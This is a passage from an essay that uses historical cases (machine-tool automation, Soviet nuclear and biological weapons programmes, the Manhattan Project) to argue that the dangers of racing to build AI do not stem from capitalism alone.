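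Later comparisons suggest that the technology alone didn't determine who controlled the machines. Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues studied British and West German factories in the early 1980s, when computers had made the machines easier to program. German companies more often let skilled workers program them on the shop floor, while British companies tended to leave programming to specialists in an office. Germany trained more skilled workers, so its managers had more reason to rely on them. If AI is similar, companies could use the same model to replace workers in one country and assist them in another.

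Noble's case supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that technology has no preordained direction and suggests that the first big buyer can strongly influence the direction it takes. The Air Force paid for both the research and the early machines, whereas the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs are tiny next to private investment, so it has much less power over what they develop.

### Dangerous races without capitalism

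The Soviet Union had no private investors or arms companies seeking profit, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at its Mayak plutonium plant and contaminated a large area, and the government kept the accident secret for decades. This history is a counterexample to the argument, made by some critics, that capitalism is to blame for the dangers of AI because companies that answer to investors can't slow down.

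A defender of the critics' view could more easily explain Soviet nuclear weapons than Soviet biological weapons as just a response to a capitalist rival. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. So a state may keep racing after its rival has stopped, if it can't check that the rival has stopped or doesn't believe the evidence.

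The American atomic bomb was also a government project, and it began out of fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. Their reasons varied, and the war with Japan was still going on, but the project no longer depended on the German threat that had started it.

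These cases show that abolishing private profit wouldn't be enough to prevent a dangerous race, but not that profit is harmless. Soviet laboratories made weapons for one customer, while AI companies also compete for hundreds of millions of users, which gives them more reasons to hurry. Markets can also increase the number of racers, which raises the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A world with one state laboratory on each side would have fewer racers, but those two might trust each other less than American companies do.
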